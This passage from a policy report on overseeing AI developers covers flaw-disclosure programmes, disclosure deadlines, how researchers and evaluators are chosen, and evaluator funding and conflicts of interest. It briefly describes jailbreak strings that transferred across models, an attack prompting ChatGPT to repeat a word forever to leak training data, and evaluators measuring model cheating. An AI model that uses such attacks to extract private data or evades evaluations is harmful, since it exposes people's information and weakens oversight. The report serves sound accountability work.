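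Second, they propose that developers run disclosure programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw and offer a legal safe harbour to those who submit them. These would cover flaws that existing programmes leave out, such as jailbreaks, which Anthropic's bug bounty excludes.

The third is a centre that would pass each report to every developer it affects. Flaws often affect more than one company's products. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that defeated the safeguards of downloadable models, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Without such a centre, a researcher who finds an attack like this would have to find the right person to tell at each company, and probably at smaller firms that have built products on the same models. Software security already has coordinators of this kind, including the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie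 Mellon.

The centre would hold an unusually valuable collection of working attacks, so it would need excellent security. It would also have to decide which companies to alert. Telling too few would leave some users exposed, but each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

Confidentiality clauses could keep invited evaluators from reporting flaws to a coordination centre. Suppose evaluators find a jailbreak while testing an unreleased OpenAI model and suspect that it also works on other companies' products. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, the discovery would be OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluators would need the company's permission to warn anyone else. Contracts should include an exception for confidential warnings to a coordination centre.

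### Deadlines and unanswered reports

Security researchers set deadlines because a company that can delay publication indefinitely has little reason to fix a flaw quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready.

AI researchers have borrowed the practice. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it produce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

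A single deadline works less well for AI flaws. A developer may be able to block a prompt within hours, but retraining a model can take months, and some weaknesses have no complete fix. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Ninety days is a reasonable default if the researcher can shorten it when attackers are already using the flaw and extend it when the developer shows that it is working on a repair. If no repair is likely, customers still need a warning so they can stop relying on the safeguard.

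Deadlines matter most when a company doesn't reply to a researcher's report. The 2024 draft by Longpre and colleagues relies on an agreed period of confidentiality, which can't be settled without a reply. A developer's policy should therefore set a default confidentiality period that starts the day the report arrives. A researcher who hears nothing can try a second contact, then ask a coordinator to approach the company, and keep dated copies of every message. If the researcher publishes after the deadline, those copies will help show that they acted in good faith.

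Delaying publication makes sense only if the findings would help someone cause harm. Reid Southen's findings about Midjourney were of little use to attackers, but they showed film-makers that the product might be reproducing their work. Evidence that a model discriminates is also usually more useful to the people affected than to attackers. A developer may deserve a few days to check the method, but a 90-day delay would mostly protect the developer from bad publicity.

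### Findings too dangerous to publish in full

Some findings will still be dangerous when the deadline passes. A prompt that reliably extracts instructions for making a pathogen may work on older or downloadable models for years. The researcher can withhold the prompt and the model's answers but publish the kind of flaw, the versions affected, how often the attack succeeded and how the developer responded. The developer gets the full report, and so should a body that can judge it independently, such as Britain's AISI.

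Other readers then have to take the researcher's word for the missing part, much as they have to take METR's. The researcher can partly remedy this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code computed from the file that changes if any character in the file does. If the developer later denies the flaw, the researcher can show the file to a trusted expert, who can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that the researcher had that exact report when the hash was published. The expert still has to run the attack to find out whether it works.

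## Who should choose the researchers?

When a report leaves something out, readers have to trust its author, which is harder if the company under study chose that author. Experts raised this concern in October 2026 about the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Both companies choose who reviews them. They also choose which outside academics get free use of their models, and don't always explain their choices.

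### How favouritism arises without bad intent

A company can end up with mostly friendly researchers even if nobody there wants to exclude critics. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company gets thousands of applications a month for its main research programme. If 3,000 arrive and someone spends ten minutes on each, reading them takes 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. Reviewers that short of time will look for shortcuts, and an obvious one is to favour familiar names. They already know that someone they have worked with is competent and discreet. Checking a stranger from a small university takes longer and is more likely to go wrong.

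The choice of topics can have a similar effect. A company supports research it considers important, and its staff tend to see the importance of problems they work on. An alignment team will readily understand a proposal to study how models deceive people, but it may not know how to assess one on whether an image generator copies artists' work. Applicants notice what gets accepted and adjust their proposals, so the company may receive few awkward ones and can truthfully say that it rarely rejects them.

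Early success also makes later success more likely. A researcher who gets access publishes sooner, and the publication strengthens her next application.

Longpre and colleagues complain that connections help applicants get in, based on what they call a "strong impression" of OpenAI's programmes. They thought a backlog and too few staff might be part of the problem. An impression is weak evidence, especially since rejected applicants have a motive to blame other people's connections, but only the companies have the figures that could test the claim.

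### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers API credits. Their programme pages and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* set out the terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual award | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in credits, rarely more |
| Who can apply | People at universities, other research organisations and nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment |
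| Topics | Alignment, fairness, misuse, effects on society and several others | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Reviews | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| News of a refusal | By email | None, and no reasons |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard public ones |
| Usage policy | Still applies | Still applies |

These programmes subsidise research more than they provide access, since applicants could buy the same service. Claiming a failure rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 trials, so $1,000 would pay for about three cents per trial, enough only for short questions. The money still matters to a researcher without a grant, and OpenAI says it particularly wants to help people with few resources. But it requires an institutional affiliation, which excludes people like Reid Southen, the artist who investigated Midjourney.

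The published criteria give the companies a lot of discretion over whom they accept. OpenAI considers whether a proposal is relevant and fits its research priorities, and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application for any reason. Neither company's programme pages give the number of awards, the refusal rate or the names of successful applicants, so outsiders can't check whether well-connected people are more likely to be accepted.

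Connections officially matter for one benefit, an exemption from Anthropic's usage policy. Joining Anthropic's programme doesn't give researchers this exemption, even for red teaming, but those who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for one. This is sensible because the employee knows the researcher and can vouch for the work, but a stranger with an equally good plan has nobody to ask. Anthropic directs people who specialise in jailbreaks to a separate bounty programme, which also requires an application.

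Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which isn't about safety, has more formal rules. In the August 2026 version, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation", a biosecurity check and awards for the highest-scoring applications, and excludes employees' close relatives. But the rules also let Anthropic choose the winners "in its sole discretion", and they don't include the method for calculating scores.

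OpenAI (2026) also set up a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to internal systems. The fellowship should increase the number of people who can do this work. It will also give OpenAI's staff another group of people they already know when they next select researchers.

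### What happened at Facebook

Facebook has tried letting outsiders choose the researchers and choosing the leading ones itself, and had trouble both ways.

In 2018 Facebook agreed to supply data to Social Science One, a project founded by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. The company was then facing a scandal because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organised academic review of the proposals. Facebook had no veto over who got the grants. The council announced the first grants in April 2019, but Facebook did not release the main dataset until February 2020, citing the difficulty of protecting users' privacy. In 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users. The outside reviewers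 who chose the researchers had no power to make Facebook deliver the data on time, and they couldn't check that it was complete.

For its studies of the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who already chaired committees at Social Science One. They recruited 15 more academics. The arrangement had serious safeguards. Facebook did not pay the academics and could not veto their findings, and the team registered its plans before analysing the data. The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one, the team reported that showing people posts in chronological order for three months had no detectable effect on their political polarisation.

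Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In "Independence by permission", published in *Science* alongside the papers, Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and how they presented the practical choices influenced which studies came first. The academics could ask for any data they knew about, but they depended on those staff to tell them what existed, and Meta had little incentive to mention data they hadn't asked about.

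A later dispute showed how much that can matter. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in people's feeds. They said the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a normal feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual, and that its results might have been different at another time.

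Choosing researchers independently and giving them independent access are separate problems. METR's investigators had difficulties with access at OpenAI, which selected the first transcripts they received of the Hugging Face attack.

### Article 40, step by step

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes the choice of researcher away from the company in some cases. Access to platform data used to depend on platforms' voluntary schemes, which limited what researchers could study, according to the Irish media regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two main routes for researchers. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, researchers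 ask the platform for data that anyone can see on its site. Under Article 40(4), which came fully into effect in October 2025, they ask a public authority for access to data that is not public. This can include people's recommendation histories and the company's internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute that monitors the system.

Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, sets out the procedure for non-public data. With some details from the Act itself, it works as follows:

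1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is usually Ireland, or to the regulator at home.
2. A home regulator gives a preliminary opinion and forwards the application.
3. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose the funding, keep the data secure, request only what the study needs and publish the results free of charge. The study must also help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to elections or to children.
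4. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to provide the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator then decides, and the two sides can try mediation.
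6. The researcher and the platform sign the necessary agreements. The regulator can end the access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

A platform that thinks a researcher has no right to any data can challenge the request in court. But it can't reject researchers because it dislikes their research question, and it has to take any objections about trade secrets to the regulator.

### What the first year showed

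The public authorities chose almost no researchers. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators were assessing the 49 applications they had received by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in September that regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data.

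Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe a rejected application for TikTok data in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator told them on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

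Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, though they note that they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. Two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so if this team could fail on so many points, less experienced applicants will probably struggle too. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A rich university can do that much more easily than a small one, so even an impartial regulator may choose the applicants with the most resources.

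Letting platforms choose has worked no better, at least at X. The Commission found that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests for public data, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). Bruns describes other tracking in which X refused about three quarters of requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received. The two figures for X may differ because they cover different periods or count different things. On either figure, a researcher's chances depended heavily on which company judged the application.

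Researchers rejected by X, however, had legal remedies that those rejected by an AI company lack. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act*, the decision treated a processing time of more than two months as an unlawful delay. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access for research ahead of Hungary's elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to rebuild its vetting so that it no longer excludes eligible researchers "in error". Samuel (2026) argues in *X's Data Access Remedies* that "in error" makes past rejections sound like honest mistakes, and that nobody can judge the new process until researchers have tried it.

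Article 40 will soon apply to a leading AI developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect researchers to be able to study, for example, how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. It is less clear how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, though they think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

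The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch set a precedent in the first week of the new rules by filing a request about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. It wanted to find out how many people still visit websites after reading a summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this, but AlgorithmWatch itself mentions only a request, which fits Weller's account better.

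Even a successful applicant would get only data, not permission to attack a model or examine its weights. The main lesson for AI testing is therefore that a public authority can take the choice of researchers away from the company, but it needs enough staff, clear instructions and a deadline.

### Five ways to choose

A developer could choose the researchers itself and publish its criteria, or let an outside panel choose them. It could also let a university or nonprofit distribute access, as Longpre and colleagues propose. A separate body could instead accredit researchers or organisations once, after which they could take on many projects. Or the developer could draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

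The table rates these designs on speed, security, expertise and the risk of capture, where the selecting body starts serving the interests it is supposed to keep in check. The ratings are judgements based partly on the experience of Facebook and the EU.

| Design | Speed | Security | Expertise | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice under published criteria | Fast if the company employs enough reviewers | Strong, since the company knows what it has to protect | Good on the models, narrower on effects on society | High, because the company interprets its own criteria |
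| Outside panel | Weeks or months per round | Good if members can see confidential material | Broad, but reviewers may prefer established names | Moderate; depends on who appoints the panel |
| University or nonprofit intermediary | Slow to set up, then fast | Varies between institutions | Good at judging people, less so at judging risks from a model | Moderate, since the intermediary wants to keep the company's support |
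| Accreditation | Slow at first, then very fast | Strong, because inspectors can check before any project starts | A high minimum, but hard on newcomers | Moderate; established evaluators may influence the standard |
| Lottery among the qualified | Fast once screening is over | As good as the screening | Average for the qualified group | Very low in the draw, higher in the screening |

Publishing the selection criteria is the easiest improvement, but it does little if the company can ignore them. The criteria would be more useful if the company also reported how many people applied, how many qualified, how many were accepted, and how many of those accepted had worked with it before.

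An outside panel stops the company from directly favouring researchers it likes, but reviewers will still tend to favour familiar names, because AI safety is a small field and they will know many of the applicants. The panel could first read the proposals without names, then check identities only for the ones it likes. It would also need some power over the access itself, which Social Science One's reviewers lacked.

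The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could be an early test of the intermediary model, because it already distributes developers' credits to researchers. However, an intermediary may avoid backing a study that could lead a developer to withhold future credits. Support from several competing developers would make the intermediary less dependent on any one of them.

Accreditation suits invited evaluators better than academics with a single project, because inspecting an organisation's computers and background checks is worth the expense only if the organisation will do many assessments. But if a developer can choose from 20 accredited organisations, it can still pick the most agreeable one. To prevent this, the accrediting body could assign the evaluator itself or draw one at random from those with the right skills.

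### A hundred applicants for 20 places

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places to study a model, and 40 of them meet the standard for competence and security. Ten of those 40 already know people at the company, and the other 30 don't. Twelve of the 40 propose studies that could embarrass the company, of whom two know people there and ten don't.

Suppose 40 researchers apply for 20 places, and the company's reviewers know ten of them. The reviewers want good research, but when two proposals seem equally strong, they lean towards people they know and questions they like. They might choose nine of the ten applicants they know and 11 of the 30 they don't, including three with awkward questions. In a lottery, each applicant would have a 50% chance.

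| Group | Qualified | Places under company choice | Average places in a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applicants | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Strangers | 30 | 11 | 15 |
| Awkward questions, from either group | 12 | 3 | 6 |

When the company chooses, an applicant it knows has a 90% chance of getting in, and a stranger has about 37%. Each decision can look fair because everyone admitted was qualified, so the pattern is visible only in the totals. A fair draw would admit three or fewer of the 12 awkward studies only about 4% of the time, so an outsider with these figures would have good reason to question the result. This wouldn't prove bias, since the awkward proposals might have been weaker, but the company would have to explain it.

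A lottery lowers the quality of the proposals accepted. If eight of the 40 proposals are outstanding, a perfect judge would accept all eight, while the lottery would accept four on average. An outside panel could reduce this loss by giving five places to the best proposals and drawing the other 15 from the remaining 35 applicants. If the panel chose five of the outstanding eight, the draw would add about one more on average, for a total of about six. Some research funders already use lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council, for instance, has awarded some grants by lot among eligible proposals since 2013.

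The lottery also shifts the argument to who qualifies for the draw. If the company screened the applicants and found reasons to disqualify six of the 12 awkward proposals, 34 applicants would enter the draw. On average, between three and four awkward studies would then be admitted, hardly more than the company would have chosen by itself. Somebody else therefore has to judge who qualifies, or at least hear appeals from disqualified applicants.

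### The developers' reply

Developers answer that they have to vet people to protect their trade secrets, which is also why they sought control over publication. An evaluator chosen by lot could learn how a company trains its models and go to work for a competitor a year later.

This is a good argument for strict vetting of people who work inside a company. It hardly applies to the credit programmes, whose participants use models that are already on sale. Someone who wants to steal secrets through the public API can pay for access. The argument also doesn't show that the company has to do the vetting. Under Article 40, a platform can object to releasing a trade secret, but a regulator decides whether the objection is justified. Similarly, a developer could be allowed to reject an evaluator for a specific security reason, such as a recent job at a rival, but be required to state the reason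 to a neutral body. The most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, justify tighter checks whoever chooses the researchers.

Developers also say that few groups have the skills, which is true of the hardest work. Only a few organisations can examine a model's internals or test the software that monitors a company's agents, and a lottery among four candidates would achieve little. This makes OpenAI's choice of its four assessors in November easy to defend.

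But the shortage is partly a result of past selection, since people learn to evaluate unreleased models mainly by getting access to them. If companies only choose organisations that have done it before, few others will gain the experience. Anthropic's three tiers offer newcomers a way in, and SecureBio, now in the lowest, started with just a pilot review. Anthropic decides each promotion, however, so an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to soften its criticism. An outside body could decide instead, based on the quality of the evaluator's published work.

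More people also have the skills to study other questions. Many people who could test whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly or gives bad medical advice know more about employment or medicine than a developer's staff do.

### Who decides that an evaluator is qualified?

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, began working on this in 2026. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively on 15 July, about the independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have. The requirements would apply when developers bring in evaluators under the EU's code of practice to assess models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A common standard would help developers who say they can't tell which organisations are competent. It would also make it harder for a developer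 to hire a weak evaluator and present the result as an independent check.

The AI Office looked for participants with a record of high-quality evaluations, influential work on AI governance, or both. Members of its existing network of evaluators could apply with less paperwork. This is a reasonable way to get expert advice quickly, but established evaluators would help set the entry requirements for their future competitors, and they could make those requirements unfair without intending to. For example, evaluators who have tested several unreleased models might see that experience as an obvious sign of competence, but requiring it would exclude everyone whom no developer has invited to do such testing.

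A practical test would be fairer to newcomers. The AI Office could give candidates a model with planted flaws, a fixed amount of time and a computing budget, and see what they find. It could inspect the candidates' computer security separately. Independence needs separate rules, because a skilled evaluator may still have financial or personal ties to the developer.

These requirements would determine who qualifies, but the developer would still choose among those who do. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The developer would not choose those experts, but the AI Office excluded the requirements for them from the workshop.

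## Who should pay the evaluators, and which ties disqualify them?

An evaluator picked by a neutral body can still have reasons to go easy on the developer. It may want another contract, or its staff may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Any of these can lead the evaluator to soften its report without being asked.

### How a tie softens a report

Evaluators constantly have to decide whether an odd result is misbehaviour or a fault in the test, how long to investigate it, and whether it belongs in the summary or an appendix. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR published all the figures, but an evaluator that wanted to please a developer could have picked one and defended the choice.

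A fee is the most obvious tie, but the hope of future work may matter more, because one harsh report can end it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Evaluators who charge nothing similarly worry about losing access. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its partly free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

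Shares are another tie. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some evaluators will come from AI companies, whose former staff usually can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator who still holds shares could lose money by writing a damaging report about the company. So could one who hopes to work there, because AI companies pay well. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in fields such as economics and philosophy.

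Financial auditing offers some evidence that these incentives matter. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. No real client or fee was involved, so just imagining the relationship seems to have changed their judgement.

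The best-known real case is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen itself collapsed the following year, so an auditor's concern for its reputation is not always enough to keep it honest. AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to bias than accountants, who at least have detailed rules for what accounts should contain.

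### Who pays now?

Most of the prominent evaluators are nonprofits that depend on donations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. One earlier source was the Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative that raised about $38 million for work by METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

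METR accepted free computing but no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR refuses donations given or directed by employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI is also supplying the computing for the first stage of Apollo's work, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

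Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August. The first evaluator that Anthropic named for embedded work was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for that work. Anthropic justified this by citing "the importance and urgency of this work" and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

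### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on which arrangements are acceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September 2026. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask for editorial control and employee-like access, and set several conditions about money and independence:

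- Leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
- It should disclose potential conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them.
- Its funding should be secure enough to survive a report that a company dislikes, and it should have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

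The signatories also want each company to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. That would make a lenient report easier to spot, because another evaluator might contradict it.

More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Leaders or staff of Transluce, METR, SecureBio and other evaluators also signed. These organisations would benefit if companies adopted the letter, because it would rule out many large consultancies that might compete with them. But many signatories have no such interest, and the condition about other business is a sensible response to what happened at Enron.

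The letter allows a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator on a flat fee may still want the contract renewed.

### Comparing the sources of money

The main alternatives differ in who could cut off an evaluator after a harsh report and who decides what it studies.

| Source | Who can withdraw the money | Who sets the agenda |
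|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer, by not renewing the contract | Mostly the developer, through the contract |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The evaluator, within what donors want to support |
| Pooled industry fund | Each developer can withdraw its share, if membership is voluntary | The fund's managers |
| Public money | The government or legislature | Officials, and the politicians above them |

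Direct fees from the developer are quick to arrange and make the company that creates the risk pay for checking it. But they leave evaluators the most exposed to pressure, because the developer can stop paying without giving a reason.

Philanthropy removes that threat, but donors may have interests of their own. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a critical blog post, traces links between evaluators, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies and their investors had this relationship with an environmental inspector.

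Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, not about anyone's intentions. His post doesn't identify a finding that a donor influenced. A donor with a stake in several AI companies has less reason to protect any one of them than that company's own managers do. But METR's ban on employees' donations would not necessarily cover an outside investor, so evaluators should at least disclose which of their large donors hold such stakes. Donors also influence what gets studied. Bak-Coleman describes much of this money as aimed at threats to humanity's survival, and a group that wanted to test hiring software for bias might have a harder time raising money.

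Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and say that large American companies pay similar amounts for financial audits. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first contributors.

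A pool reduces the damage that one company can do by withdrawing its money. Suppose five developers each spend $60 billion and so contribute $30 million. If one leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its $150 million, whereas an evaluator that relied on that developer's fees would lose all its income. However, all the companies might want the same subject to go unstudied, such as how fast AI is speeding up their own research. If they could influence the fund's managers or leave together, the fund would have little protection. Long funding commitments would help, and so would keeping developers off the committee that chooses projects.

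An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to try this model. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, and later also paid auditors for accuracy, we can't attribute all of the improvement to the pool. Checking a reading from a chimney is also much easier than checking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

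Public money can free evaluators from depending on companies or donors. Britain's AISI shows that a government can run a capable evaluator. But a government that counts on AI for economic growth may not want bad news either, and a new government can change the evaluator's budget or priorities. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* called for a body that would handle accreditation as well as funding.

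The developer controls the evaluator's access no matter who pays. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four, so it cut back its assessment. More donor funding would not have given it more time. But an evaluator with secure funding can refuse bad terms without having to lay off staff.

### The case for and against Accenture

Hiring a large commercial firm could solve the shortage of evaluators. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Six people from METR can't examine everything at Anthropic, and other developers need evaluators too. Accenture can recruit on a much larger scale and already has the security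 and legal staff that a small nonprofit would have to find. It is also big enough to survive losing an evaluation contract.

Accenture has much more than an evaluation contract to lose. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on the model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude while also evaluating Anthropic. If Faculty found that Anthropic's safeguards were poor, Accenture, its parent company, might have to explain this to its customers.

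That resembles the arrangement at Enron, where the auditor also had other valuable business with the company it was checking. It also appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business, as Tom's Guide points out. NPR reports that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. Tom's Guide also reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but this doesn't reduce Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

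Separating Faculty's staff and bonuses from the sales business would help somewhat, though Faculty and the sales business would still answer to the same top management. Accenture might make better use of its size by doing work that others can easily check, such as confirming that monitoring covers every system Anthropic says it covers. An evaluator without a stake in Claude's sales could then make the harder judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other large firms without such a partnership could do more, if they can hire people with the skills.

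### What should evaluators disclose?

A complete ban on ties would leave few evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

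Several evaluators use AEF-1, a voluntary disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the 19-page standard for gaps. The most serious is in the employment question, which asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no.

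This has already happened with METR's November study of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the question. METR did report the talks in its list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the question didn't require it to. He also found that one contributor to METR's four-company study, which covered OpenAI, used to work at OpenAI, and that the study's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

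AEF-1 forbids the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, which might welcome a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investment alone would be a poor reason to exclude one of the few organisations that specialise in models' internals.

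Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it leaves readers to work out how much to discount a report, and most can't. METR's policy has a useful test for its own staff, who write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. If so, someone else should make the judgement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a workable compromise, which lets experts with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work, but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

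Holding shares in the developer should probably disqualify a person from a project, unless they can sell the shares first. So should being in active talks about a job there. Replacing one person on a team is much less disruptive than disqualifying the whole organisation.

### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period is a wait between evaluating a company and working for it. American financial law imposes a short one by barring an audit firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI would make a job offer less useful as a reward, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career. A young researcher who might want to join Anthropic one day might apply there straight away instead of becoming an evaluator, and METR already has trouble hiring.

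It would be fairer to put most of the burden on the developer, which could promise not to recruit anyone from an evaluation team during the project or for a year afterwards. The evaluator's staff could still work for other developers. It is harder to justify a waiting period for people who leave a developer to join an evaluator, because recent employees know where the company's problems are. They could start by evaluating a different company's models, though their old employer might then worry about its secrets.

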